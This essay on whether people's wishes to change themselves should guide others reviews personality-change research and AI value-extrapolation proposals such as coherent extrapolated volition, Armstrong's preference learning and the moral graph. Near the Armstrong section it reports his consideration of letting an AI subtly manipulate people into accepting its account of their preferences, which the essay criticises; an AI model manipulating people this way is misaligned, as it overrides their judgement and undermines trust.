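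So a person can sincerely want a trait and still object to one way of getting it. Ruth might want to be calm before meetings but refuse a calming drug because she would feel like someone else on it. Anyone who treated her wish as permission to give her the drug would have misunderstood her. The studies didn't ask about other specific methods, such as therapy or practice, so they can't show which ones people would accept.

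This reluctance is also not very fixed. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing fundamental traits, and were then no less willing to enhance those than other traits. It is therefore risky to treat people's sense of what would change them as a settled fact about them.

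### What should guide the people who act for someone

Psychology experiments can show what people regard as someone's true self, but they don't answer the ethical question of whether that self should have authority over how others treat the person. The two questions are easy to confuse. Research on dementia suggests that when ordinary people decide whether to respect a patient's new preference, they care about whether the patient is still truly herself, as well as whether she can think clearly.

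People who act on their beliefs about someone's true self will often be acting on their own values. A liberal friend might encourage the closeted man to accept his desires, while a conservative friend might help him fight them, and each could believe he was being loyal to the real man. Asking friends what the man really values wouldn't avoid this problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) notes that people's beliefs about what someone values also depend on whether they approve of his behaviour. The man's own account may be mistaken, but it doesn't depend on his friends' politics.

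Even if we knew which view was most fully someone's own, the third premise could still be false. One reason to follow a person's wishes is that it is good for her to get what she wants. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) defends a theory of this kind but gives second-order desires no priority. On this theory, getting what she wants is good for her only if she is genuinely attracted to it, and not merely disposed to try to get it.

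Heathwood gives the example of a smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes but resists because his desire not to smoke is stronger. At every moment he gets what he most wants, but the month is miserable. If he then died of an unrelated brain aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. Quitting is usually good for people because of its later effects, so satisfying the wish to quit need not be good for them in itself. The same could be true of Ruth if someone made her go to the gym and she never came to like it.

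But acting for someone involves more than making her life go better. The smoker may have a right to quit even if it makes him miserable, and his friends should not slip him cigarettes even though they have heard about the aneurysm. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting a person means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. On this view, the closeted man's wish would have less weight because it rests on a mistake, but his friends would still have to respect his choices. They could tell him why they think he is wrong, but not manage his life for him.

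Some philosophers want to give certain preferences more authority than this. *What I really really want* (2025) argues that some of the preferences people already have are "true" ones with a special status, and that satisfying these is good for them. It concludes that people who design nudges should try to identify these preferences. This is a reasonable aim, but a second-order wish isn't a "true" preference just because it is second-order. We would need to know why the person has the wish, whether she would keep it if she were better informed, and what she would let others do about it. We can't learn any of this from a rating of how much Ruth wants to change.

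## Whether people become what they said they wanted to be

Suppose Ruth says in January that she wants to be calmer, and by June she is. Her wish to change may not be the reason she did. Wanting a change, trying to make it, changing, and being glad of the change afterwards are four different things, and any of them can happen without the others. Ruth might want to be calmer and do nothing about it, or try hard and fail. She might become calmer only because her most difficult client left. She might also realize in June that her nerves used to make her prepare for meetings, and wish she were nervous again.

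Psychologists use the term volitional personality change when someone's personality changes in the way they wanted it to. The term suggests that the person caused the change, but many studies measure only the goal and the later trait, so Ruth's luck with her client would count as a success. Researchers know most about people's goals and how their traits change, less about their efforts to change, and very little about whether they are glad of the result.

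### What a wish predicts by itself

Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week experiments. The first had 135 undergraduates and the second 151, as Jarrett (2015) reports in *You can change your personality at will*. Students said at the start how they wanted to change, and rated their own traits every week. In both experiments, students who wanted more of a trait tended to gain more of it than the others. In the second, students also reported whether they had done specific things associated with each trait, and this behaviour changed in the direction they wanted too. Jarrett calls the changes very modest.

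*Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* pools 12 such studies, covering 2,238 people. The link between goals and growth was strongest for extraversion and emotional stability, where people with strong goals gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than others. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) used the same analysis in the supplement to *A systematic review of volitional personality change research* to estimate that someone with a strong wish to change gains an average of 0.14 standard deviations over three months. They compare this with 0.04 for people in general, a figure they took from other research. On a questionnaire with 12 statements per trait and a standard deviation of 0.6, Ruth would gain about 0.14 standard deviations by moving one step up the five-point scale on one statement.

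Even this small gain doesn't appear in every study. Haehner and colleagues concluded that goals are only weakly related to change when people get no help. The studies that found a link tended to be short and to use college students. One study that found no link, by Robinson and colleagues, measured people twice, a year apart. Lücke, Quintus and colleagues followed 382 adults for two years to look at how important a goal was to someone and how feasible it was. In *You can’t always get what you want*, they suggest that the evidence is mixed partly because earlier researchers ignored both.

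Part of the link could also come from day-to-day noise in people's self-ratings. If Ruth first rates herself after a bad night, her return to normal by the next week will look like the start of the change she wanted. Having 16 weekly ratings reduces this problem, but if a researcher fits a straight line through them, about a third of the error in the first rating still ends up in the estimated change. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the positive results, because the problem should be worst in a study with only two ratings, and Robinson and colleagues had only two and found no link.

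A wish to change could work without deliberate effort if someone who wants to be outgoing starts to see herself as outgoing and acts a little more like it. But most people will presumably have to make an effort. The psychologist Erica Baranski, who led the survey of students in 56 countries and territories, says in Neuroscience News' *Want to change your personality* that change may be less likely "when individuals are left to their own devices".

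### Plans, tasks and follow-through

Hudson and Fraley also tested two ways of helping students change. In the first experiment, each week half the students had to list three ways they might achieve the change they wanted. These students changed less in the desired direction than those who received no prompts. Jarrett thinks this was probably because their plans were too vague, such as "be more sociable".

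In the second experiment, half the students learned to write specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend and inviting him to lunch. They also wrote plans of the form "if I'm in situation X, then I will do Y", which psychologists call implementation intentions. These students changed more than the others. Because the training was randomly assigned, this is evidence that the plans helped, whereas the link between goals and change could have some other cause.

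But the experiments couldn't show whether students had to carry out their plans. Everyone in the planning groups wrote the same number of plans, and students rated their success from 0 to 100, which doesn't mean much for a goal like being more social. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) therefore gave 377 students ready-made tasks for 15 weeks. They asked 11 personality researchers for ideas and developed 50 "challenges" for each Big Five trait, many in steps of increasing difficulty. A student who wanted to be more extraverted could begin by thinking of questions to ask people, then say hello to someone new, then introduce herself, and finally introduce herself and ask two of the questions.

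Each week, students chose which challenges to accept and reported how often they had completed the previous week's. Completing challenges predicted change in their traits, but accepting them did not. This result separates intending from doing more clearly than any other in this research, and it suggests that even a sincere plan leads to little change unless the person acts on it.

It is weaker evidence that the challenges caused the change, because nobody assigned students at random to complete them. A student who is becoming more outgoing for other reasons will find it easier to introduce herself to strangers. Many students also left early. On average, students took part in 11 of the 15 weeks, and those who were more conscientious at the start tended to stay longer.

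The challenges for emotional stability had to be indirect, because telling someone to stop feeling angry is not much help. Students were to exercise or seek company, for example, because earlier research suggested that these reduce negative emotions. A student could therefore complete every challenge without practising emotional stability itself.

### The PEACH trial

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest trial, which tested the PEACH coaching app. The three-month program recruited 1,523 German-speaking adults in Switzerland who wanted to change one trait and were not in psychotherapy.

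Participants exchanged messages with a chatbot twice a day and received information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the app also included a digital journal, video clips, reminders of the person's goal and a new topic each week. The researchers wanted participants to notice the gap between how they were and how they wanted to be, use their existing strengths, reflect on their habits and practise new behaviour.

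Some participants had to wait a month before starting. Those who started at once reported greater changes than those still waiting. Participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase (*d* = 0.52), and those who wanted less of one reported a decrease (*d* = −0.58). If the standard deviation is again 0.6, the increase equals moving up one step on almost four of the twelve statements.

The waiting group received the app after the first month, so the randomized comparison covers only that month. It doesn't show how much people would have changed over three months without the app. People on a waiting list also know they haven't had any help yet, which may affect how they rate themselves.

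The dropout rate is a bigger worry. Only 552 of the 1,523 participants filled in the questionnaire at the end of the program, and people who felt they were getting nowhere were probably more likely to stop. If those who left had not changed at all, the average change among everyone who started would be little more than a third of the change among those who finished. That assumption is pessimistic, but the results are a better guide to people who keep using the app than to people who only download it.

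Among those who finished, the changes were uneven. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, people who wanted to be more extraverted became much more sociable by their own account, but not more assertive or energetic. Those who wanted to be more conscientious became moderately more productive and organized, but not more responsible.

Friends, relatives and partners noticed changes in participants who wanted to increase a trait (*d* = 0.35). They reported a smaller change, which could have been due to chance, in participants who wanted to decrease one (*d* = −0.22). Both the participants and the people who knew them still reported the changes three months after the program ended.

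In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) studied what people did during the program, using weekly reports from 679 participants who wanted more emotional stability, conscientiousness or extraversion. After a week in which people had used their strengths, gained insight and practised more than they usually did, they tended to feel and act more extraverted or more emotionally stable the next week. A one-year follow-up that Allemand and colleagues cite found that the changes had lasted or even continued, although many more participants had dropped out by then.

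### The overall estimate and two newer trials

Haehner and colleagues combined seven studies of programs like these and found an average change of *d* = 0.22 in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from just above zero to 0.43. They also report results for each trait separately.

| Trait | Number of estimates | Average change in the intended direction (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
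|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Emotional stability | 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Openness | 5 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 |

These figures measure how much people changed over a program, without subtracting the change they might have made anyway. People with strong goals and no program gain about 0.14 in three months, so the programs may add less than the table suggests. However, the two estimates come from different studies, so we can't simply subtract one from the other.

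The change from before a program to a later follow-up was larger, at 0.37. But the studies with a follow-up had already found a larger change than the rest by the end of the program, averaging 0.31, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily show that people go on improving by themselves. Participants in all the studies Haehner and colleagues reviewed averaged about 26 years old, and about two-thirds were women.

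Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, studied 165 people across a wider age range, from 19 to 78. Participants met in small groups for eight weekly sessions, the first half on stress and emotions and the second half on social skills. Their ratings of their own emotional stability rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the gain remained a year later among the 100 who answered. Extraversion rose by about 0.2 points, but a year later it averaged less than 0.1 points above its starting level. The project had a waiting list, but these results cover only people who took the course.

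The older participants had less desire than the younger ones to become more extraverted, but their extraversion increased about as much. They also did more of the weekly tasks, so effort may matter more than the strength of the wish, although the two age groups presumably differed in other ways.

Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues tested a 12-week program on people with multiple sclerosis and healthy adults over 60 (*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, 2025). Participants chose the values that mattered most to them and set goals to match. Someone who valued spirituality, for instance, might read a religious text for five minutes every weekday evening. An app tracked participants' progress, and a coach called them regularly.

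Of the 60 people who began, 44 finished. On one questionnaire, those who had the coaching became more conscientious than those on a waiting list (*p* = .015; a difference this large would be unusual if the program did nothing). On the other questionnaire, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of .05 (*p* = .053). The trial is mildly encouraging, but too small to settle much. It is also of little use for understanding change goals, because the researchers recruited the people with multiple sclerosis for their low conscientiousness scores, whether or not they wanted to become more conscientious.

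### Changing a trait nobody chose

SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes two four-month studies in which Hudson tested whether people can change a trait only if they want to. In the first, he randomly assigned 175 students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability. In the second, more than 400 students chose a trait, but half of them unknowingly received tasks for a different one.

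Students who completed more of the conscientiousness tasks, such as cleaning their desks or writing to-do lists, became more conscientious even if they hadn't chosen the trait and didn't know the purpose of the tasks. The emotional stability tasks helped only students who had chosen to work on that trait. For the others, the tasks did nothing or made matters worse. Hudson guesses that people can become more organized by doing such tasks even if they don't care about changing, but that journaling calms only people who want it to.

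In the published peer review of Haehner and colleagues' article, an anonymous reviewer objects that choosing a trait is different from valuing it, so these studies may not show change without motivation. Most students would probably like to be better organized, and could think the tasks worthwhile without having picked them. The reviewer also cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which people changed more on traits they wanted to change for their own reasons than on traits they felt they had to change. The objection seems fair, because few of the students are likely to have been against becoming more conscientious, even though they hadn't chosen it.

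Students in Hudson's research on dark traits came closer to changing against their wishes. Most high scorers wanted to become more Machiavellian, but when Hudson gave students tasks to increase their agreeableness, their dark traits decreased as well. A student who wanted to be both kinder and better at manipulating people would have got the first wish but moved somewhat further from the second. People can also reduce such traits on purpose. In *Volitional Change in Pathological Traits* (Rufino, Hudson and Briskin, 2024), goals to reduce some unhealthy traits predicted change in them.

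### Changing, or only giving different answers

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Someone who has spent three months trying to be more outgoing may rate herself higher even if she behaves much as before, because she wants to please the researchers or feels that her effort must have achieved something. She may also have started to read the questions differently. After weeks of thinking about sociability, she might count chatting to a cashier as being outgoing.

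Reports of specific behaviour leave less room for this. Jarrett points out that it is easier to remember whether you hugged someone today than how talkative you have been. But in Hudson and Fraley's second experiment, the students still reported their own behaviour.

In the PEACH trial, sociability was the only one of the three facets of extraversion that rose. Wishful answers could produce this pattern without any real change, because sociability is also the facet people most want to increase. The pattern does seem to count against people giving themselves better marks overall, which would probably have raised all three facets.

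The results from Hudson's students who weren't told what their tasks were for are better evidence, because those students had less reason to exaggerate their conscientiousness. Some may well have guessed the purpose, though, from repeated instructions to do things like tidy their desks.

The strongest support comes from the reports of friends and relatives, who saw increases without having gone through the program. However, they may have known what the participant was working on and looked for signs of it. The PEACH researchers had usable reports from other people for only 342 participants. When they analysed the three most popular goals separately, the changes other people saw were small and could have been due to chance.

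Küchler and colleagues also used a measure that is harder to influence on purpose, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words on a screen as fast as they can. If a person sorts faster when words for herself are grouped with "calm" than when words for other people are, she is taken to associate herself with calmness. By this measure, participants became more extraverted but no more emotionally stable. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* reports two other studies in which emotional stability didn't rise as expected on a measure of this kind, and in one of them it fell. Psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is and what it measures, so finding no change doesn't prove that the self-ratings were wrong.

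Oddly, both self-ratings and test scores for extraversion rose mainly in the first four weeks, before the course had reached social skills. Spending two hours a week in a room with strangers may itself have been good practice, or people may have expected a self-improvement course to improve them generally.

The evidence that people really change is better for extraversion and conscientiousness than for emotional stability, the trait people most often name when asked what they are trying to change. This may be partly because calmness is hard for others to see. Research on psychotherapy is more favourable. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* summarises a review of 207 clinical studies, which found that neuroticism decreased more than any other trait changed, mostly within the first couple of months, and that the improvement lasted. But those patients had gone to a professional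 with a problem, so their situation was very different from that of people who only say on a questionnaire that they would like to worry less.

Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, conclude that small changes are possible but that developing a completely different personality is difficult. A shy man can probably become somewhat less shy, but the studies give little reason to expect that he will become very outgoing, even if he wants to.

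### Being glad of the change

None of the results so far come from asking people whether they were glad they had changed. The table shows how each of the main studies measured wanting to change, trying to change and actually changing, and the closest it came to measuring whether people were glad they had.

| Study | Wanting | Trying | Changing | Being glad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson and Fraley | Change goals | Weekly plans | Self-ratings and reported behaviour | Indirectly, through fading goals |
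| Hudson and colleagues (2018) | Choice of traits | Challenges accepted and completed | Self-ratings | No |
| Stieger and colleagues | Choice of one goal | Weekly reports of practice | Self-ratings and informant reports | Indirectly, through life satisfaction |
| Hudson's two studies, in SMU | Chosen or assigned trait | Tasks completed | Self-ratings | No |
| Küchler and colleagues | Desire to improve | Weekly tasks | Self-ratings and the association test | No |
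| Jaworski and colleagues | Chosen values, not traits | Goals tracked in the app | Self-ratings | No |

Hudson and Fraley found that as students' traits changed in the direction they wanted, their goals to change those traits faded. We would expect this if the students were getting what they had asked for, and it suggests that they weren't simply giving up.

But a shrinking goal is weak evidence that someone is glad to have changed. People report on the questionnaire how much they want to change from how they are now, so Ruth's goal will shrink as she gets closer to the calmness she wanted, even if she has never considered whether being calmer has done her any good. It would also shrink if she found that being calmer made her careless and decided that halfway was enough. We can infer at most that she hasn't raised her target as fast as she has approached it.

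Satisfaction with life is another indirect sign. Haehner and colleagues cite two analyses of PEACH data in which trait changes went together with increases in life satisfaction and self-esteem. But people can be happier without approving of how they have changed. A man who becomes less conscientious may enjoy his evenings more and still think he has changed for the worse. Finishing a demanding program could also make people feel better about themselves and their lives, whatever they think of their new traits.

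Evidence of regret is just as scarce. Haehner and colleagues report that goals and programs sometimes coincided with unwanted changes, but by "unwanted" they mean contrary to the person's original goal. A person could later welcome such a change, or regret one they had aimed for. A follow-up might also miss these regrets, because people who dislike a program's effects can delete the app and ignore the next questionnaire.

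The most recent review, by Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Development*, describes these programs as helping people change in line with "self-endorsed goals". People endorse these goals before they have lived with the change. Asselmann and colleagues call for longer follow-ups, more ratings by other people, more measures of behaviour, and comparison groups that do some other activity instead of waiting. They also warn that such programs could harm people or pressure them to conform. Pressure would make people's answers hard to interpret even if they were asked directly whether they were glad they had changed. For example, a quiet woman whose colleagues have nagged her for years to speak up may say she is glad she became more outgoing when she is actually glad that the nagging has stopped.

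## What AI proposals mean by extrapolating human values

To act on what people would want if they were improved, an AI would have to predict whether they would be glad of the result. Psychologists have studied this question the least. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) describes what such a prediction should capture, but not how to make it. The AI would start from what it knows about a person, perhaps a complete readout of their brain, then do "something complicated" to work out what the person wants. The paper explains the idea mostly through examples, many about a man called Fred.

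### What Fred asks for and what he wants

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. If a friend who knows the diamond is in box B gives him box A, the friend does what Fred asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

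Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what went wrong when Fred chose box A: Fred would have been happier with B, he will look back and wish he had chosen B, he wanted A only because he thought it contained the diamond, and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four favor B here, but they can give different answers when a choice changes the person who makes it. If a drug made Ruth stop caring about her clients, she might be happier and never regret taking it, even though she would refuse it now if she knew what it did.

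Other questions require much more extrapolation. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and we want to know what code he would write for an advanced AI. He would need years of education first, and the AI he wrote would depend on how his life went. But even Fred as he is now wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he has never heard of AI or paperclips. Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make an extrapolation doubtful.

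| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Fred won't want a banana if he gets one, but will complain if he doesn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred now, and how shaky the steps towards it are | Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short |

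At a medium distance, Fred would need a lot of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious to him in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should extrapolate only a short distance from what the friend wants now. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too inclined to run each other's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful AI. He thinks a genie would not have helped Fred if it warned him that his wish was deadly and then granted it on his orders.

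### Knowing more and thinking faster

CEV is what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster", if they were closer to being who they wish they were, and if they "had grown up farther together". "Knew more" covers the diamond example. To illustrate "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simpler plan with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. Thinking faster also includes thinking better, although a much cleverer Fred might want things that today's Fred couldn't understand.

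In these examples, Fred and the banana-seeker only find better ways to get what they already wanted. The third clause is more contentious because it lets the AI set aside some of what a person wants now.

### Being more the people we wished we were

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred consciously thinks murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve. Murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. In the harder version, Fred has decided to murder Steve, he says, because Steve hurts people.

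In Yudkowsky's example, an AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his other reasons are rationalisations. Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his desire to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that no such beings exist. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who rejects the plan to kill Steve and is horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

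The last step of this argument proves little by itself. If we took away most of a mother's love for her son, she might well regret the years she had spent on him, but this wouldn't show that she doesn't really want to look after him. Unlike Fred, who already wants to lose his hatred, the mother doesn't want to lose her love. So the argument depends on Fred's wish to change himself, and on the prediction that he will keep that wish once he knows more.

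Fred's case is also easy because nearly everyone thinks he shouldn't kill Steve. If he were instead in love with a man and hoped to become a celestial being without lust, the same steps could imply that the affair is not part of his volition.

Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would see Fred's later horror as much like his regret about box A. But learning where the diamond is only corrects a mistake, while losing his hatred changes what Fred cares about. The two are alike only if Fred's wish to stop hating already has some authority over the hatred, and Frankfurt and Watson disagree about whether such wishes do.

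The order in which the AI applies the clauses can also change the result. If the AI first corrects the closeted man's belief that homosexuality is wrong, he no longer wants to stop being attracted to men, so he stays attracted to them. If it grants his wish first, he stops being attracted to men, and he may not want to change back when he learns that nothing was wrong with him.

Yudkowsky seems to prefer correcting beliefs first, at least for wisdom. He points out that people can't define wisdom by asking what they would think if they were wiser, because they would already need the definition. They can ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask again from that improved position. But he would also let the system try a different order if the first produced no agreement among people, and agreement isn't evidence that the second order represents anyone better.

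### Human, humane and what people want counted

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, as humans, wish they were, so "humane" doesn't stand for a list of virtues. He objects to an AI that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred, because somebody must first judge compassion to be better. He would rather the AI extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements.

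The clause will therefore make people kinder only if they wish to be kinder, or would wish it after learning and thinking more. A wish to be more cunning would count too, and some of Hudson's students did want to become more Machiavellian. Yudkowsky guesses that most people have some yearning to be better, but he says he is relying on intuition and calls this "worthless reasoning". He takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people care about being nice. In that case, he would not adjust the system to get a nicer answer. He would, however, allow the programmers to switch it off, or to appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only approve or reject it.

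Under a later clause, wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out Fred's volition, the AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire included in it. Someone can want a desire left out without wanting to be rid of it. For example, a man may enjoy malicious gossip and have no wish to stop enjoying it, but still not want an AI to take it into account when planning the future. Studies of change goals and desired attitudes measure whether people want to be different, not which desires they would leave out.

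Extrapolating people's wishes to be better can make it easier or harder to predict what they would want. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might be certain to move to Australia if he were nicer, so extrapolating his wish to be nicer makes his choice easier to predict. But if he doesn't know what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty could affect millions of other decisions. Ruth might be torn between becoming gentler and becoming more ambitious, and she would want different jobs, friends and cities depending on which she became.

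### Growing up together, and why "don't" carries further than "do"

The fourth clause is there because people don't develop alone. Yudkowsky wants the AI to include other people's influence on Fred, especially the kinds that make people nicer, rather than model the person Fred would become in a padded cell. But people might not want every influence included, and his example is the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

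The AI then looks for wishes that different people's extrapolated selves share. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. The AI should leave people's options open where their futures depend on decisions they haven't made. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

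Distance matters most when improved people want something that present people can't understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He thinks it takes less influence to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. His rule is also a sensible precaution against bad predictions, since people who wrongly avoid one thing keep far more options than people wrongly pushed into a particular future.

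By this reasoning, an AI could give some weight to objections from a distant, kinder Ruth, but would need much better evidence before following her instructions to give up bookkeeping. But Yudkowsky became less sure of the rule while writing the paper. He decided that requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, so he moved his rules about agreement and influence out of the core proposal and wrote that they might or might not return.

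### From wished-for selves to self-control

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, changes the third clause to describe what people would want if they knew themselves perfectly and had "better self-control or self-modification ability". Its short list of improvements also leaves out growing up together.

The original clause describes the person someone wishes to be, while the new one gives them an ability to use as they like. With more self-control, Ruth would go to the gym on Tuesdays but might hate every minute. With the ability to modify herself, she could make herself look forward to going, or she could stay home and remove her guilt about it. Arbital concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. In Fred's case, the part that gains control could be his hatred.

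The emphasis on self-knowledge makes some cases easier. A man might think he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards the people who wear them and would change his mind, even if he had never wished to be less bitter. Fred might similarly give up his plan once he saw that his concern for Steve's victims was an excuse. Self-knowledge wouldn't be enough for Ruth, who already knows that she doesn't feel like exercising.

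According to the page, CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI, but a possible one for a later AI. The page also predicts that people will agree about only some things, such as not being killed by an AI that makes paperclips. It says the AI should leave choices such as pizza toppings to each person.

### Armstrong's weighted wishes

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to work out a person's current preferences. He argued that behaviour alone can't reveal them. For example, someone may stay at home because they want to rest, or because they want to exercise but are bad at getting themselves to do it.

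Armstrong therefore starts from the comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, which he calls partial preferences. The AI would learn what these are and how strong they are by asking short hypothetical questions, because long or strange ones might create preferences that weren't there before. It would then generalise the partial preferences to new situations and add them up, weighted by strength. The result is a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the person prefers it.

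Armstrong uses wishes about other wishes, such as "I want to be more generous", to raise or lower the weight of other preferences. He calls these wishes meta-preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, with each level changing how the AI handles the next.

Suppose Ruth's desire to stay at home has a weight of 5 and her desire to exercise a weight of 4. If her wish to feel like exercising is strong enough to move two points from the first to the second, she prefers to exercise, by 6 to 3. If it moves only a quarter of a point, she still prefers to stay at home. A half-hearted wish to change oneself therefore doesn't override a strong desire, which seems right for the doctor who wished he cared less about medicine after one bad day.

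Ruth's wish to be calmer would be treated differently, because it is about herself rather than her preferences. Armstrong calls such wishes identity preferences. He thinks they may be more fragile than preferences about the rest of the world, and suggests that the AI might give most weight to the least satisfied one, so that gains elsewhere couldn't make up for a serious loss. Because this method counts change goals and second-order desires differently, an AI that confused the two could give the wrong answer.

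Armstrong's method also treats Fred's hatred differently. Fred's wish to lose it would reduce its weight, but whatever was left would still count, and the AI would look for a compromise. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The method would correct Fred's false beliefs but wouldn't try to make him good, and Armstrong says the result will be evil if the person is evil.

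The method describes a person at one time, so it is less suited to someone who wants to keep growing. Armstrong lists moral growth as a problem he hasn't solved. An AI could make people's values gradually less selfish, but this feels like cheating to him because the end result is already known. He also expects people to say "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in the process, but also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting the result. Acceptance gained through manipulation would not be evidence that the AI had understood them.

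*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent. Armstrong says the exercise suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He leaves the preferences of whole populations for separate work. *Combining individual preference utility functions* notes that one could weight people's preferences by intensity and add them, but that many preferences, such as a wish to spread one's religion, are about how other people live.

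### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried their method on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about what to do when she is considering an abortion. They then discussed with the language model GPT-4 what a chatbot should consider when it answers.

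GPT-4 asked participants what they paid attention to in meaningful choices of their own, and tried to get past slogans like "abortion is murder". It summarised their answers on a "values card". A card might describe looking for more experienced people in a girl's life who could give her perspective. Cards include only considerations that people think are part of living well, not merely practical ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for somewhere intimate counts as a value. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

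To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When most people agreed, the researchers recorded a link between the two values. The final "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages. If one person judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, D gets some credit from both judgements. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion most often expressed, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

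About 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place. That is a good sign for a process that covers abortion and other divisive topics, but participants can think their value was placed fairly without wanting to live by a wiser one. A person can read about a fictional mother who becomes more patient and agree that she is wiser, but not want to become more patient himself. The interview comes closest to people's wishes about themselves when GPT-4 asks about someone they admire, which it does only if other questions haven't worked.

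The stories are also a weakness, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed partly because GPT-4's stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the reverse change and see whether people still preferred the original direction.

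They think their method improves on CEV, which they say treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI infers from their behaviour. This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky's paper, where the AI learns about Fred's hatred by looking inside his mind. Their case is stronger when it comes to the result, a list of values and links that anyone can inspect. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add links for people to check. In Yudkowsky's terms, it would cover a long distance in short steps, with people judging each one. The study supports combining judgements over only about one step, and nobody knows whether people would still endorse the values at the end of a long chain.

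### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader research programme to which all three developers of the moral graph contributed. It proposes that both AI systems and institutions, such as companies and markets, should work from "thick models of value". These models include some account of what a value is and why people hold it, whereas a preference ranking records only that someone prefers one thing to another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that AI alignment should stop treating preferences as basic.

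The programme has no single method for finding out what people value. A model might count something as a value only if people consider it part of living well, as the moral graph does. It might require a value to come from real moral situations, or to remain useful across many of them. It might also treat one value as an improvement on another if the first corrects something the second missed. To combine two values, it would look for a third that explains when each applies. For example, respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

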